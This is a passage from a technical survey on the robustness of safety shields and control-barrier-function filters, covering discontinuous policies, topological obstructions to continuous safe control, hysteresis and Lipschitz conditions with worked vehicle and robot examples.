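| Position (m) | 47.9895 | 47.9905 | 0.001 |
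| Velocity (m/s) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Position after 0.1 s | 48.9945 | 48.9855 | 0.009 |
| Velocity after 0.1 s | 10.1 | 9.9 | 0.2 |

The difference has grown from 0.001 to 0.2, a ratio of about 200. If the cars start a thousandth of a millimetre apart, the velocities still differ by 0.2 m/s and the ratio is about 200,000. The ratio grows without limit as the starting gap shrinks, so no finite L_cl holds for every such pair.

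This calculation does not involve model error. Suppose the rear car is the model and the front car is the machine, and some earlier error put them a millimetre apart. Even if the model is perfect from then on, their velocities differ by 0.2 m/s one step later. A smaller initial error makes the two less likely to end up on opposite sides of the switch, but if they do, the velocity gap is the same.

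A cruder bound stays finite and does not depend on the policy. Two accelerations between −1 and +1 differ by at most 2, so the velocity gap grows by at most 0.2 m/s plus the model error in each interval. Even with a perfect model, this allows a gap of 10 m/s after 50 intervals, which is the car's whole speed.

The worst case is also rare. At 10 m/s the car makes a decision about once every metre, so if the decision points are randomly positioned, the switching point falls within a given one-millimetre gap about once in a thousand trips. This rarity doesn't lower the Lipschitz constant, which has to hold for every trip.

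### Trajectories that part and stay safe

The rear car accelerates for one interval, fails the next test and then brakes to a stop at 99.9995 metres. The front car brakes immediately and stops at 97.9905 metres. Their separation has grown from one millimetre to about two metres, but both cars stop short of the wall.

The shield's induction proof covers both cars because it applies to each trajectory separately. The claim "the car stops before the wall" therefore holds for both cars despite the jump, although no Lipschitz transfer bound could have extended it from one to the other. The stronger claim "the car stops within the last metre before the wall" is true of the rear car but false of the front one.

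### An infinite bound with acceptable behaviour

Trajectories that separate at a jump can also come back together. Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, give a one-dimensional example. MPC stands for model predictive control. At each step, the controller uses a model to compute the cheapest sequence of actions over a short horizon, applies the first action and then plans again. In the example, the dynamics are

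x' = x(5u + 1/(1 + (x − 1)²)), with u between 0 and 1.

The controller plans two steps ahead and must bring the state between −0.5 and 0.5 by the second step, with an objective that heavily penalizes acting. From a state just below 0.655, it does nothing, and the state moves to 0.586 and then to 0.5. From a state just above 0.655, doing nothing would leave the state slightly outside the target range after two steps. The controller therefore applies an action of about 0.86, which moves the state to 3.414, and the state then returns to 0.5 without further action. The two trajectories start almost at the same point, are 2.83 apart after one step, and are almost together again after two.

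L_cl is infinite here, yet Allan and colleagues prove that the system is robustly stable. If disturbances are small enough, the state ends up near zero, and its distance from zero shrinks to nothing as the disturbances do. Because the optimal cost is discontinuous, their proof uses the cost of a fixed plan, which changes continuously with the state. After each step the controller already has a usable plan, made up of the rest of the old plan and one action from a controller trusted near the target. A small disturbance raises this plan's cost only slightly, and the plan the controller adopts has no higher cost.

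Rawlings extends the result to controllers with discrete actuators, since the proof does not need a connected set of actions. However, the continuous actuators must be able to stabilise the system near the target by themselves, because the theory allows only small actions there, which a discrete actuator cannot make.

Neither result guarantees that the state stays within hard limits, which is what a shield needs most. Allan and colleagues replace those limits with penalties, because a small disturbance can push a trajectory into an obstacle that the plan only just avoided. Their theorem is about convergence to a target, and the state may slightly violate the limits along the way.

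### Transferred claims that are false

In other systems, a claim holds for the model but fails for the machine, however small the model error. Suppose a robot drives along a corridor for ten steps to a junction. Let y be its sideways offset from the centre line, positive to the right. At the junction, the policy turns right if y ≥ 0 and left if y < 0, and the robot then moves 0.1 metres in that direction per step for ten steps. A charging station occupies offsets of 0.9 metres and above.

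In the model, the robot starts at y = 0, drives straight, turns right and reaches the charger at y = 1. The real floor slopes slightly, so the real robot drifts left by ε at every step. It reaches the junction at y = −10ε, turns left and finishes at y = −1 − 20ε, about two metres from the predicted position, even if ε is only a nanometre.

The usual remedy is to shrink the target, which here would mean removing a strip two metres wide from the edge of the charging station. Requiring the robot to start some distance from the centre line works better. If it starts at offset d to the right of the line, it still turns right as long as 10ε is at most d. But if the claim covers every start from y = 0 upwards, no positive error is small enough to guarantee a right turn.

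In some systems even a margin at the start is useless. Teel, in *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control*, warns that discontinuous feedback does not always cause problems but sometimes has no robustness at all. His example has two state variables and continuous dynamics:

x₁' = x₁(1 − u), x₂' = ‖x‖u, with u between −1 and 1.

A predictive controller plans two steps ahead and must end at the origin. If x₁ is not zero, only u = 1 followed by u = 0 works, moving the state to (0, ‖x‖) and then to (0, 0). If x₁ is zero, u = 0 reaches the origin in one step. The policy therefore jumps between 1 and 0 at x₁ = 0, and the modeled state always reaches the origin within two steps.

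Suppose the real system adds a small constant δ to both variables at every step. After each step x₁ equals δ instead of zero, so the controller chooses u = 1 again and never takes the final step, and x₂ grows by at least δ each time. With δ = 0.001 and a start at (1, 1), x₂ is about 1.415 after one step and more than 2.4 after a thousand. The robot at the junction failed only if it started too close to the switching surface, but Teel's system fails from every start because the planned path always passes through x₁ = 0 and the slightest error makes the real system miss it.

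Grimm, Tuna and colleagues showed in *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (2004) that some predictive controllers that stabilise the model fail under arbitrarily small disturbances. The examples in their 2003 conference paper, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control*, involve either limits on the state or a required end state combined with a short planning horizon. Small disturbances can then hold the system far from its target, even though the controller can still find a valid plan at every step. This failure requires both the policy and the optimal cost to be discontinuous somewhere inside the region where the controller can find a plan. It does not arise for linear systems with convex constraints.

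The failure requires those discontinuities, but they do not guarantee it, since Allan and colleagues' example has both and is still robust. Pannocchia (2011) credits the same group with a sharper criterion. Convergence survives small errors if and only if some continuous Lyapunov function falls at every step by at least a positive amount that depends continuously on the distance to the target.

Teel's system cannot have such a function. Suppose V were one. The system moves from (δ, 1) to (0, √(1 + δ²)), and V must fall by at least a fixed positive amount, however small δ is. As δ shrinks to zero, both states approach (0, 1), so by continuity V(0, 1) would have to be smaller than itself.

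An equivalent test that is easier to picture is to allow the action from either side on the switching surface and check whether every resulting trajectory still converges. Teel's system fails this test because u = 1 becomes possible at x₁ = 0 and keeps the state at (0, ‖x‖) forever.

The theorem concerns convergence, but the same check helps with other claims. Allowing a left turn at y = 0 shows that the claim about the charger is false. Letting the car take either action on its switching surface does no harm, because the model car then stops at or before the wall. A small extra margin covers a small error in the brakes.

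### Where a learned shield and an ideal shield disagree

So far the machine and the model have used the same shield. But a shield that uses a learned model to decide whether a state is recoverable has a slightly different switching surface from an ideal shield, which would use the real dynamics. Between the two surfaces, one shield applies the nominal action while the other overrides it.

The model error limits the width of this band. Let m(x) be the margin by which the tested trajectory passes or fails under the real dynamics, and let m̂(x) be the margin under the model. Both trajectories start in the same state, take the same first action and then follow the backup policy. No switch occurs during the backup, so if the backup policy is Lipschitz, the recursion for the gap applies. With L_b for the closed-loop constant under the backup policy, the trajectories differ after T steps by at most

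E = ε(1 + L_b + … + L_b^(T−1)).

If the margin is a distance, m and m̂ differ by at most E, and the shields can disagree only where m(x) lies between −E and E. If m changes by at least c for each metre moved across the boundary, the surfaces where the two shields switch are at most E/c apart. The transfer bound therefore still holds for the margin, although it fails for the shielded policy.

Suppose again that the car's real brakes deliver 0.9 m/s² instead of the model's 1 m/s². At 10 m/s, the model-based shield allows acceleration up to 47.99 metres, but an ideal shield would allow it only up to 42.32 metres. The band between these limits is 5.67 metres wide because the error adds up over about a hundred intervals of braking. The car crosses the band in a little over half a second and starts to brake too late to avoid the wall. If the real brakes deliver 0.99 m/s², the band is about half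 a metre wide, so its width is roughly proportional to the model error.

The direction of the error matters more than its size. If the real brakes deliver 1.1 m/s², the band is 4.64 metres wide, but within it the shield brakes when it could have let the car accelerate. The car loses time but is not endangered. A designer who does not know the direction can require m̂(x) ≥ E before the nominal action passes. The shield then errs only by overriding unnecessarily, though it may do so in states whose true margin is as large as 2E.

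The recursion also assumes that the model and the machine take the same action in the same state, which fails inside the band if the proof describes the ideal shield and the machine runs the learned one. Their accelerations there differ by 2 m/s², so the one-step difference is about 0.2 m/s, even if the model's error is a thousandth of that. A better model narrows the band but does not reduce the difference inside it. Using the learned shield in the proof restores the match until an engineer retrains the model, which moves the switching surface.

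## Tasks in which every safe policy is discontinuous

The jumps described so far come from the way engineers build controllers. In some tasks, however, a smoother design cannot remove them, because every policy that avoids the obstacle and still reaches the goal has to jump somewhere. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) proves two theorems about such tasks and tests the idea on simulated vehicles and a mobile robot.

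### A barrier across the road

Suppose a vehicle drives forward at 1 m/s and cannot stop. Its policy sets only the sideways speed u, between −1 and 1 m/s, with positive values to the left. A barrier one metre ahead blocks every offset y between −0.5 and 0.5 metres from the centre line. The vehicle may start at any offset from −0.6 to 0.6 metres.

From y = 0.6 the vehicle has to pass on the left, because steering right at full speed for one second would only bring it to −0.4, where it would hit the barrier. From y = −0.6 it has to pass on the right for the same reason. If the policy is Lipschitz, the offset at which the vehicle reaches the barrier varies continuously with its starting offset. This arrival offset is at least 0.5 from y = 0.6 and at most −0.5 from y = −0.6, so from some start in between the vehicle hits the middle of the barrier. A policy that steers fully left when y ≥ 0 and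 fully right otherwise is safe from every start.

### The loop argument

Zou and colleagues extend this reasoning to any number of state variables. They work in continuous time and require the system to stay within its safety limits and to be in a goal set at time T. Their central notion is contractibility. A set of states is contractible, in their sense, if every closed loop in it can shrink to a single point without leaving the safe states. (Topologists use the word for a stronger property.)

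A ring of starting states around a pillar is like a rubber band lying on the floor around its base. The goal is a small patch of floor elsewhere. The band can stretch and slide, but it cannot shrink to a point or move onto the patch without passing through the pillar.

The infeasibility theorem concerns starting sets that contain such a ring. If the dynamics are Lipschitz, the goal set is contractible and the starting set is not, then no Lipschitz policy brings every start safely to the goal by time T. The proof is by contradiction:

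1. Assume that such a policy exists. The closed loop is then Lipschitz, so each start has exactly one trajectory, and the state at any later time depends continuously on the start.
2. Release all the starts on the ring at once. At every moment their states form a closed loop, which moves and deforms continuously through safe states.
3. At time T the whole loop lies in the goal set, where it can shrink to a point.
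4. Joining these two motions shrinks the original ring to a point through safe states, which the pillar makes impossible.

The proof needs L_π to be finite but places no limit on its size, so making the policy steeper does not help.

The suboptimality theorem covers starting sets without a ring. Suppose the best trajectory from start a passes the obstacle on the right and the best one from start b passes it on the left. Joined through the goal set and the starting set, the two trajectories form a loop around the obstacle, so no continuous policy can produce both. A continuous policy may still be safe if it passes on the same side from every start, but it then takes a longer path than necessary from some starts.

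Neither theorem covers the barrier example. Its starts form a line segment, which is contractible, so the infeasibility theorem does not apply. However, because sideways speed is limited, safe trajectories must pass the barrier on the left from some starts and on the right from others, and the lemma behind both theorems then rules out a continuous safe policy. If the vehicle starts one metre further back, it has two seconds to move sideways, and "always steer right" is continuous and safe.

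The idea predates its use in reinforcement learning. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, illustrates it with a dog that has to go left or right around an obstacle to reach a motionless cat. Milnor proved that the set of states from which a smooth system converges to a stable point has the same topology as Euclidean space. Sontag derives the discontinuity from this theorem, because the plane minus an obstacle has a hole and Euclidean space does not.

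Sontag also shows that a task can require a discontinuous policy even without obstacles. A shopping cart with fixed back wheels cannot move directly sideways. Brockett proved that a continuous policy can stabilise a system at a target only if the available velocities near the target include small ones in every direction. The cart does not meet this condition, so no continuous policy based on position and heading alone can park it reliably.

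### What the experiments found

Zou and colleagues trained a discontinuous policy with their algorithm, MUPO. The network proposes two actions, gives each a weight, and applies the one with the larger weight. They capped the network's Lipschitz constant at 1 during training so that the jump in the action comes from switching proposals instead of a steep slope. For comparison, they trained continuous policies with two standard algorithms, SAC and DSAC.

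In one simulated task, the vehicle had to steer around a stationary obstacle in its path. In the other, it had to speed up or slow down to avoid a vehicle approaching from the left. From randomly chosen starts, MUPO and DSAC earned similar rewards and both seemed safe. Zou and colleagues then started the vehicle in the steering task at lateral positions of −0.01, 0 and +0.01 metres. Between these starts, the MUPO policy switched abruptly from steering to one side to steering to the other. The DSAC policy changed its steering gradually, steered too little near the centre and violated the safety constraint.

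In another experiment, a Geekplus M200 mobile robot drove at 0.3 m/s towards a square obstacle in the middle of its path. With the continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started from the sides but hit it when it started from the center. With the discontinuous policy, it avoided the obstacle from every starting position tested.

One collision shows that this trained policy can fail. The successful runs are much weaker evidence that it is safe, and the paper does not report how many runs the robot made. Even after ten runs without a collision, the collision rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

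The experiments also do not test the infeasibility theorem, because the starts lay on one side of the obstacle instead of surrounding it. Zou and colleagues conclude that only a discontinuous policy can guarantee safety in these tasks. To support that, they would need to show that the vehicle had too little room or time for any single side to work from every start, as in the barrier example. The results show that two training methods produced policies that steered between left and right, but not that every continuous policy must do so.

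### How rare the failures are

Zou and colleagues report that the violating starts make up a tiny fraction of the state space and lie less than a centimetre from the centre. This is why random testing misses them. If the dangerous band were one centimetre wide on a road four metres wide, there would be a 78% chance that a hundred random starts all missed it.

In the barrier example, the band is narrower when the policy is steeper. The policy u = 5y, capped at −1 and 1, steers away from the centre line and hits the barrier only from starts within 6 millimetres of that line. For u = 10y, the distance falls to a quarter of a millimetre.

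The length covered by the failing starts can never reach zero. Under a policy with constant L_π, the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of at most e^(L_π) in one second. The arrival offsets have to cover the whole metre of barrier, so the failing starts cover at least e^(−L_π) metres. Getting them to cover less than a millionth of a metre therefore requires a policy with e^(L_π) greater than a million. The same factor appears in a transfer bound, so the bound for a continuous policy with very few failing starts is finite but nearly useless.

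The share of states from which the continuous policy fails can also understate the risk, because a vehicle that tracks the centre line spends most of its time close to those states.

### Ways around the theorem

The theorem applies only when the system must reach its goal. If a robot can stand still, "never move" is a continuous policy that avoids every collision, and the shielded car could always brake. A shield that only has to prevent collisions therefore need not be discontinuous. But if a continuous filter prevents collisions from starting points all around an obstacle, the robot will never reach the goal from some of those points. Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2019), in *A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space*, point out that this obstruction applies to control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a system may approach the edge of its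 safe set.

Restricting the starting set can also remove the obstruction. For the ring around the pillar, excluding a short arc is enough, because the remaining starts no longer enclose the pillar. A continuous policy may then reach the goal from all of them, if the dynamics allow it, with trajectories from near the two ends of the gap going opposite ways around the pillar.

Zou and colleagues' theorem covers policies that depend only on the current state. A continuous policy that also depends on time can park the shopping cart, according to a result of Coron's that Sontag cites. Time dependence does not help with the pillar, because the ring still moves continuously.

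Continuous memory fails for a similar reason. Belabbas and Ko (2024) prove in *Dynamic Global Feedback Stabilization* that a controller with a smoothly evolving internal state can stabilise a target from every state only if the state space is contractible, meaning that it can be continuously shrunk to a point within itself. A plane with a hole is not contractible.

Randomness alone does not remove the difficulty either. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) studies robot policies that turn random noise into an action through a continuous map. If the safe actions in some state form separate groups, such as "left" and "right", such a policy that uses both must sometimes produce an unsafe action between them.

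Their bound depends on W/L, where the groups are at least 2W apart and L is the map's Lipschitz constant with respect to the noise. If two groups are equally likely and L is ten times W, at least 8% of actions are unsafe. Soh and Lim suggest making a discrete choice between the groups before generating the action. The policy then has to keep to that choice, because a vehicle that chose again at every step could alternate between left and right until it hit the obstacle.

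*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) adds that such a map drops some groups altogether if its Lipschitz constant is restricted too tightly. Dropping groups can be safer near an obstacle, because a policy that always goes left never takes the unsafe middle course.

### Measurement noise and hysteresis

A discontinuous policy solves the barrier problem only if the sensor measures the vehicle's position exactly. Suppose the sensor can be wrong by up to one millimetre. The vehicle is half a millimetre left of the centre line, but the sensor places it half a millimetre to the right, so the vehicle steers right, back towards the line. If the error reverses whenever the vehicle crosses the line, the vehicle stays near the centre and drives into the barrier.

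Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues prove in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance* that this weakness is general. If a policy without memory, continuous or not, sends some states past one side of an obstacle and neighbouring states past the other, an arbitrarily small error signal can hold the system near the dividing surface until it crashes. MUPO's policy has no memory, so it is vulnerable to such errors too.

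This is a worst case, in which the errors are chosen to do harm. Random errors do less damage, but they smooth the policy. If the sensor error is uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1 metres, the left-or-right policy has an average sideways velocity of 10y near the centre. With very fast sampling, it therefore behaves like the continuous policy u = 10y and again fails when it starts close to the line.

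*Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) shows this weakness in simulations of a trained policy. The policy chose among five steering commands for a vehicle moving forward at constant speed. With measurement noise of magnitude 0.1, the vehicle passed the obstacle when it started at ±0.15 but crashed when it started at zero.

The policy without memory could fail with sensor errors of a millimetre, but a controller with memory that can jump tolerates much larger ones. In the barrier example, such a controller stores either "left" or "right" and steers fully in that direction. It changes "left" to "right" only if the sensor reads above 0.25 metres, and "right" to "left" only if it reads below −0.25. Between these thresholds it keeps its stored direction, which is called hysteresis. If sensor errors stay below 0.25 metres, a vehicle that has just switched to "right"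 is to the right of the centre line and moving further away, so no error of that size can make it switch back. The vehicle clears the barrier from every permitted start, whichever direction is stored at the beginning.

Sanfelice and colleagues' controller applies the same principle to more general systems. Each route has its own cost function, and the controller changes route only when the current route's cost exceeds that of the best alternative by a set factor. In one simulation, noise of magnitude 0.08 pushed the vehicle off its first route. The controller switched once, and the vehicle passed the obstacle on the other side.

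De Priester and colleagues add hysteresis to a learned policy by finding the states where the policy divides, splitting the state space there and extending the two parts so that they overlap. They then train a separate policy on each part. The overlap must be wider than the expected noise. In the obstacle task, the resulting controller reached the target from all five starts tested, whichever policy it started with. Five starts are few, but the overlap rule explains why the method should work from others.

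Sontag describes another remedy, holding each decision for a minimum time. In the barrier example with errors of up to one centimetre, holding the steering for slightly more than 0.02 seconds moves the vehicle far enough from the line for the next reading to show the correct side, but sampling too fast would bring back the trap.

Some discontinuous policies can tolerate small measurement errors without memory. According to Sontag, a memoryless policy that stabilises a system despite such errors exists if and only if there is a continuously differentiable Lyapunov function that some action can always lower. No such function exists when the system must avoid an obstacle that it can pass on either side.

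Hysteresis does not make the transfer bound finite. Near a threshold, a tiny difference can decide whether the controller changes its stored direction, so the model and the machine may safely pass the barrier on opposite sides. One design in *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) keeps the control input smooth when the stored direction changes, so the vehicle's steering need not jerk. The stored direction still jumps, and the vehicle's position alone still does not determine which way it will go.

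## Safety filters that change the action continuously

A shield that only has to prevent violations can often avoid jumps by projecting the nominal action onto the set of safe actions instead of replacing it with a backup action. Designers usually define the safe actions with a control barrier function (CBF), a function h of the state that is non-negative on the safe set of states.

### The nearest safe action

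Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u. Then h changes at the rate ∇h·f + ∇h·g u, and the barrier condition is

∇h·f + ∇h·g u + α(h) ≥ 0.

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Under this condition, h can fall quickly deep inside the safe set, where α(h) is large, but cannot fall at the edge, where α(h) is zero. The function h is a CBF if every safe state has at least one action that meets the condition.

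Among the actions that meet it, the filter applies the one closest to π_nom(x). Write b for ∇h·g, and s for the left-hand side of the condition when u is the nominal action. If s is zero or positive, the filter leaves the nominal action alone. If s is negative, the permitted actions form a half-space that excludes the nominal action. The shortest way into a half-space is perpendicular to its boundary, which here means along b. Moving a distance d in that direction raises the left-hand side by d‖b‖, so the filter has to move the action by |s|/‖b‖:

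u*(x) = π_nom(x) if s ≥ 0, and u*(x) = π_nom(x) + (|s|/‖b‖²) bᵀ if s < 0.

*Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers* (Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés, 2023) gives this formula for a nominal action of zero and notes that a change of variables extends it to any other nominal action.

The filter starts to intervene where s passes through zero. Its correction, |s|/‖b‖, is zero there and grows as the state moves further into the active region. A replacement shield, by contrast, uses only the sign of its margin.

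For the car and the wall, take h = P − p − v²/2, the distance between the car's resting point and the wall. It changes at the rate −v(1 + a), where a is the acceleration. If α(h) = αh for a constant α, the barrier condition becomes a ≤ αh/v − 1. The nominal policy always accelerates at 1 m/s², so the filter applies the smaller of 1 and αh/v − 1. At 10 m/s with α = 1 per second, the car accelerates fully until h falls to 20 metres. Closer in, the permitted acceleration falls linearly with h and reaches −1 m/s² when h is zero. At this speed, moving the car forward by a millimetre changes its acceleration by at most 0.0001 m/s², whereas the switching shield could change it by 2 m/s².

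Inside the active region the barrier condition holds with equality, so h falls at the rate αh. If two cars stay in this region and their margins initially differ by one metre, the difference shrinks to 37 centimetres in one second.

### Conditions for Lipschitz continuity

Most filters have several constraints, such as one for each obstacle and each actuator limit, and solve a small optimisation problem at every state. Mestres and colleagues collect theorems on how smoothly the solution depends on the state. A constraint is active if the chosen action satisfies it with equality, and constraint gradients are taken with respect to the action. Slater's condition holds at a state if some action satisfies every constraint with strict inequality. The results in the table assume a smooth nominal policy and constraints that are convex in the action and, unless stated otherwise, twice continuously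 differentiable.

| Condition on the constraints | Regularity of the filter |
|---|---|
| The gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent | Locally Lipschitz |
| Slater's condition, and the gradients of each subset of active constraints keep the same rank nearby | Locally Lipschitz |
| Slater's condition, with a single control input and constraints affine in it | Locally Lipschitz |
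| Slater's condition alone | Pointwise Lipschitz, but not always locally |
| Slater's condition, with constraints that are continuous but not differentiable in the state | Continuous, but not always pointwise Lipschitz |
| No Slater's condition, but all nearby states have permitted actions of limited size | Bounded nearby, but possibly discontinuous |
| None of these | Possibly discontinuous and unbounded |

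A small example shows why Slater's condition matters. Let the nominal action be 2 and the constraint be xu ≤ 0, for scalars x and u. When x < 0, the constraint permits every positive action, so the filter applies 2. When x > 0, it forbids every positive action, so the filter applies 0. At x = 0, xu is zero for every action, so no action satisfies the constraint strictly. Slater's condition therefore fails at the point where the filter's output jumps from 2 to 0.

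Engineers can check Slater's condition at a state without computing the filter's action. If the constraints are affine in the action, solving one linear program is enough. The car has a single input, so its filter is locally Lipschitz wherever Slater's condition holds, which is everywhere except at rest against the wall.

### Robinson's counterexample

Slater's condition alone does not give a locally Lipschitz filter, even with smooth constraints. The standard example, due to Robinson, has two state variables and four control inputs. The filter picks the smallest action that satisfies

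u₃ − u₂ ≥ 1, u₃ + u₂ ≥ 1, u₃ − u₁ ≥ 1, u₃ + u₁ + x₁u₄ ≥ 1 + x₂.

Slater's condition holds in every state, because a large enough u₃ meets all four constraints with room to spare.

When x₂ is zero, the smallest action is (0, 0, 1, 0). If x₁ is positive and x₂ rises slightly above zero, the left-hand side of the last constraint has to rise by x₂. The filter can raise it by increasing either u₁ and u₃ together or u₄ alone. Increasing u₁ and u₃ adds about one unit to the action's squared length for each unit gained, because u₃ is already 1. Increasing u₄ adds almost nothing at first, because u₄ starts at zero. The filter therefore uses u₄ alone and sets it to x₂/x₁, until x₂ reaches x₁²/2 and both options increase the squared length at the same rate.

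For a small positive s, the states (s, 0) and (s, s²/2) are s²/2 apart, but u₄ is 0 at the first and s/2 at the second. The ratio of the change in action to the change in state is therefore at least 1/s, which is 100 for s = 0.01 and 1,000 for s = 0.001, so no constant bounds the ratio near the origin. Between the origin and a nearby state, u₄ changes by at most about half the distance between them, so the filter is pointwise Lipschitz at the origin.

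Mestres and colleagues use this filter to show that pointwise continuity is not enough for a transfer bound. In their system, x₁ rises at the constant rate 1/2 and x₂ rises at the rate u₄. Two trajectories start at the origin, one with x₂ = 0 throughout and the other with x₂ = t²/8. Both satisfy the same equations with the same policy and no model error, so a transfer bound would have to give a gap of zero, but they are 1/8 apart at time 1.

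A tiny disturbance can determine which of them occurs. If it pushes x₂ from zero to one millionth at time 0.0028, the deviation grows about 125,000-fold, to 1/8, by time 1.

Pointwise continuity guarantees a unique trajectory in two special cases, when the system starts at an equilibrium and when it has only one state variable. Even then, uniqueness does not limit how fast two nearby trajectories separate, and the transfer bound requires such a limit.

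### Where a nearest-action filter jumps

Slater's condition can fail in very simple systems. Alyaseen and colleagues take a double integrator, an object whose acceleration is the control input, and keep its position x₁ and velocity x₂ inside the unit disc. The barrier function is h = 1 − x₁² − x₂², the nominal action is zero, and α(h) = h. The condition is then

h − 2x₂(x₁ + u) ≥ 0.

On the edge of the disc h is zero, so if the object is moving outwards, the filter has to apply u = −x₁. This action tends to −1 as the state moves along the circle towards (1, 0). On the horizontal axis the velocity is zero, so the condition holds for every action and the filter applies 0. Near (1, 0), the state on the circle with x₂ = 0.001 and the state directly below it on the axis are only 0.001 apart, but their actions differ by almost 1. The filter is therefore discontinuous at (1, 0) and, by symmetry,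 at (−1, 0).

At (1, 0) the object is at rest, so its acceleration has no immediate effect on h. The barrier condition therefore permits an outward push, even though any outward push takes the object out of the disc at once. So a policy can meet the condition at every state and still be unsafe. The usual safety proof also requires the policy to be Lipschitz. A Lipschitz policy would have to apply an action close to −1 at (1, 0) because it has to do so at neighbouring states.

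Alyaseen and colleagues prove that the filter can be discontinuous only at boundary states where ∇h·f and ∇h·g are both zero. These states depend on the safe set alone. Changing α does not affect them on the boundary, because α(0) = 0. (A badly chosen α can add such states in the interior, but a larger α removes them.) Replacing h with another barrier function for the same set does not affect them either, because both gradients are perpendicular to the boundary and differ only by a positive factor, so the products are zero at the same states.

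The nominal policy cannot change where these states are, but it affects whether the filtered action jumps there. In the disc, the policy u = −x₁, which has Lipschitz constant 1, keeps h constant, so it passes the test everywhere and the filter never intervenes. The jump therefore comes from keeping the action as close as possible to a nominal action of zero. Unlike the obstacle tasks that Zou and colleagues studied, the disc task does not require a jump.

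The problem is worse if control authority fades as the object slows down. When Alyaseen and colleagues multiply the effect of the action by x₂², the required action on the circle becomes −x₁/x₂², which is about −100 at a velocity of 0.1 and about −10,000 at 0.01. The filter always applies the smallest correction that meets the barrier condition, so if that correction is unbounded, no bounded policy meets the condition.

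The car's filter has the same defect as the disc's. When the car is at rest against the wall, ∇h·f and ∇h·g are both zero, because each equals −v. As the car approaches that state, the slope of the acceleration with respect to position, α/v, grows without limit.

Tuning α will not cure this, but a smaller safe set will. Suppose the car must keep a distance of at least v from the wall at speeds up to 1 m/s, and at least v²/2 + 1/2 at higher speeds. This costs at most half a metre of road. The new ∇h·g is never zero, and at low speed the acceleration limit becomes

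a ≤ α(P − p) − (α + 1)v.

With α = 1, the filtered acceleration changes by at most 1 m/s² for each metre of position and 3 m/s² for each metre per second of velocity, so the filter is now Lipschitz everywhere.

The low-speed rule is a higher-order barrier condition. The distance to the wall, P − p, changes at the rate −v, which does not include the acceleration. The method therefore sets a speed limit based on the distance, then applies a barrier condition to the gap between the speed and that limit, whose rate of change does include the acceleration. This rule alone would not suit a fast car, because at 10 m/s and 10 metres from the wall it would require braking at 10 m/s², ten times what the brakes can deliver.

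The rule is also affine, meaning that the limit is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each state variable. A designer can give a learned policy this form in a layer next to the constraint. The policy's Lipschitz constant within the layer is then the norm of its gain matrix. If the dynamics are linear and the layer has flat sides, the speed at which the state approaches the constraint is also affine. This speed is therefore greatest at a corner, so checking the corners proves the property for the whole layer.

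### Formulas for several constraints

When a filter has several constraints, its action depends on which are active. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, derive a formula for each combination of active constraints. They treat the active constraints as equations and solve for the correction as a weighted sum of their gradients. Each formula is valid in the region of states where no weight is negative and the other constraints hold strictly. These regions cover the domain without overlapping. If the active constraints' gradients are linearly independent, the filter is smooth inside each region and locally Lipschitz across the boundaries.

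If the dynamics, the nominal policy and the barrier functions are all affine, and α is linear, the action in region i is K_i x + κ_i. The filter then has the Lipschitz constant

L_π = max ‖K_i‖,

taken over all the regions, on any convex set of states. To prove this, follow the straight line between two states. Within each region the action changes by at most ‖K_i‖ times the distance travelled, and at each crossing continuity ensures that nothing is added. A switching shield would add a jump at the crossing, which no K_i accounts for.

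A robot moves on a line with a wall at x = 1. Its action is its velocity, and its nominal action is always 1. With h = 1 − x, the filter applies the smaller of 1 and α(1 − x). The gain is 0 where the filter applies 1 and −α where it applies α(1 − x), so L_π = α.

The number of regions can double with each added constraint, so listing them all soon becomes impractical. The paper's algorithm instead keeps the formula from the previous step while its conditions still hold. In a simulation of an aircraft's roll and yaw, the algorithm had to search for a new region at only 8 of 3,000 steps. The simulation allowed constraint violations at a penalty so that the problem always had a solution. The aircraft stayed within its limits, but the barrier proof no longer guarantees this when violations are allowed.

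The geometry is much simpler when the system has a single bounded input. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (Fikri, 2026) combines the actuator's limits with higher-order barrier conditions that allow for disturbances and model error. The permitted inputs form an interval, and the filter replaces the nominal input with the nearest point in that interval. As long as the interval is not empty, the filtered policy's Lipschitz constant is at most the largest of the Lipschitz constants of the nominal policy and the interval's two endpoints.

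When the interval is empty, no input meets all the conditions, so Fikri computes a reserve that becomes negative exactly when the interval is empty. In simulations of a two-wheeled balancing robot under 16 extreme combinations of model error, the filter kept the robot safe with a torque limit of 1.18 newton-metres. The smallest reserve was about 0.007 newton-metres, less than 1% of the limit, so the robot came close to having no permitted input.

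### Blending and penalties

A filter can also gradually increase its correction as the system approaches the boundary. In *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering*, Smaili and Berkane (2025) design filters for robots that detect obstacles only within a limited range. One of their designs replaces the hard constraint with a penalty for breaking the barrier condition. The penalty is zero at margins of δ or more and grows without bound towards the boundary. Minimising the sum of the penalty and the squared correction gives a fraction of the full barrier correction that rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

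Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 1 m/s, h is its distance from the wall in metres, and α(h) = h. The ordinary barrier filter caps its speed at h m/s. With δ = 0.5 metres and the cubic fade that Smaili and Berkane suggest, the filter applies half of the correction at h = 0.25, so the robot drives at 0.625 m/s there instead of 0.25 m/s. This is faster than the barrier condition allows, but the robot still cannot reach the wall because the filter approaches the full correction as h approaches 0.

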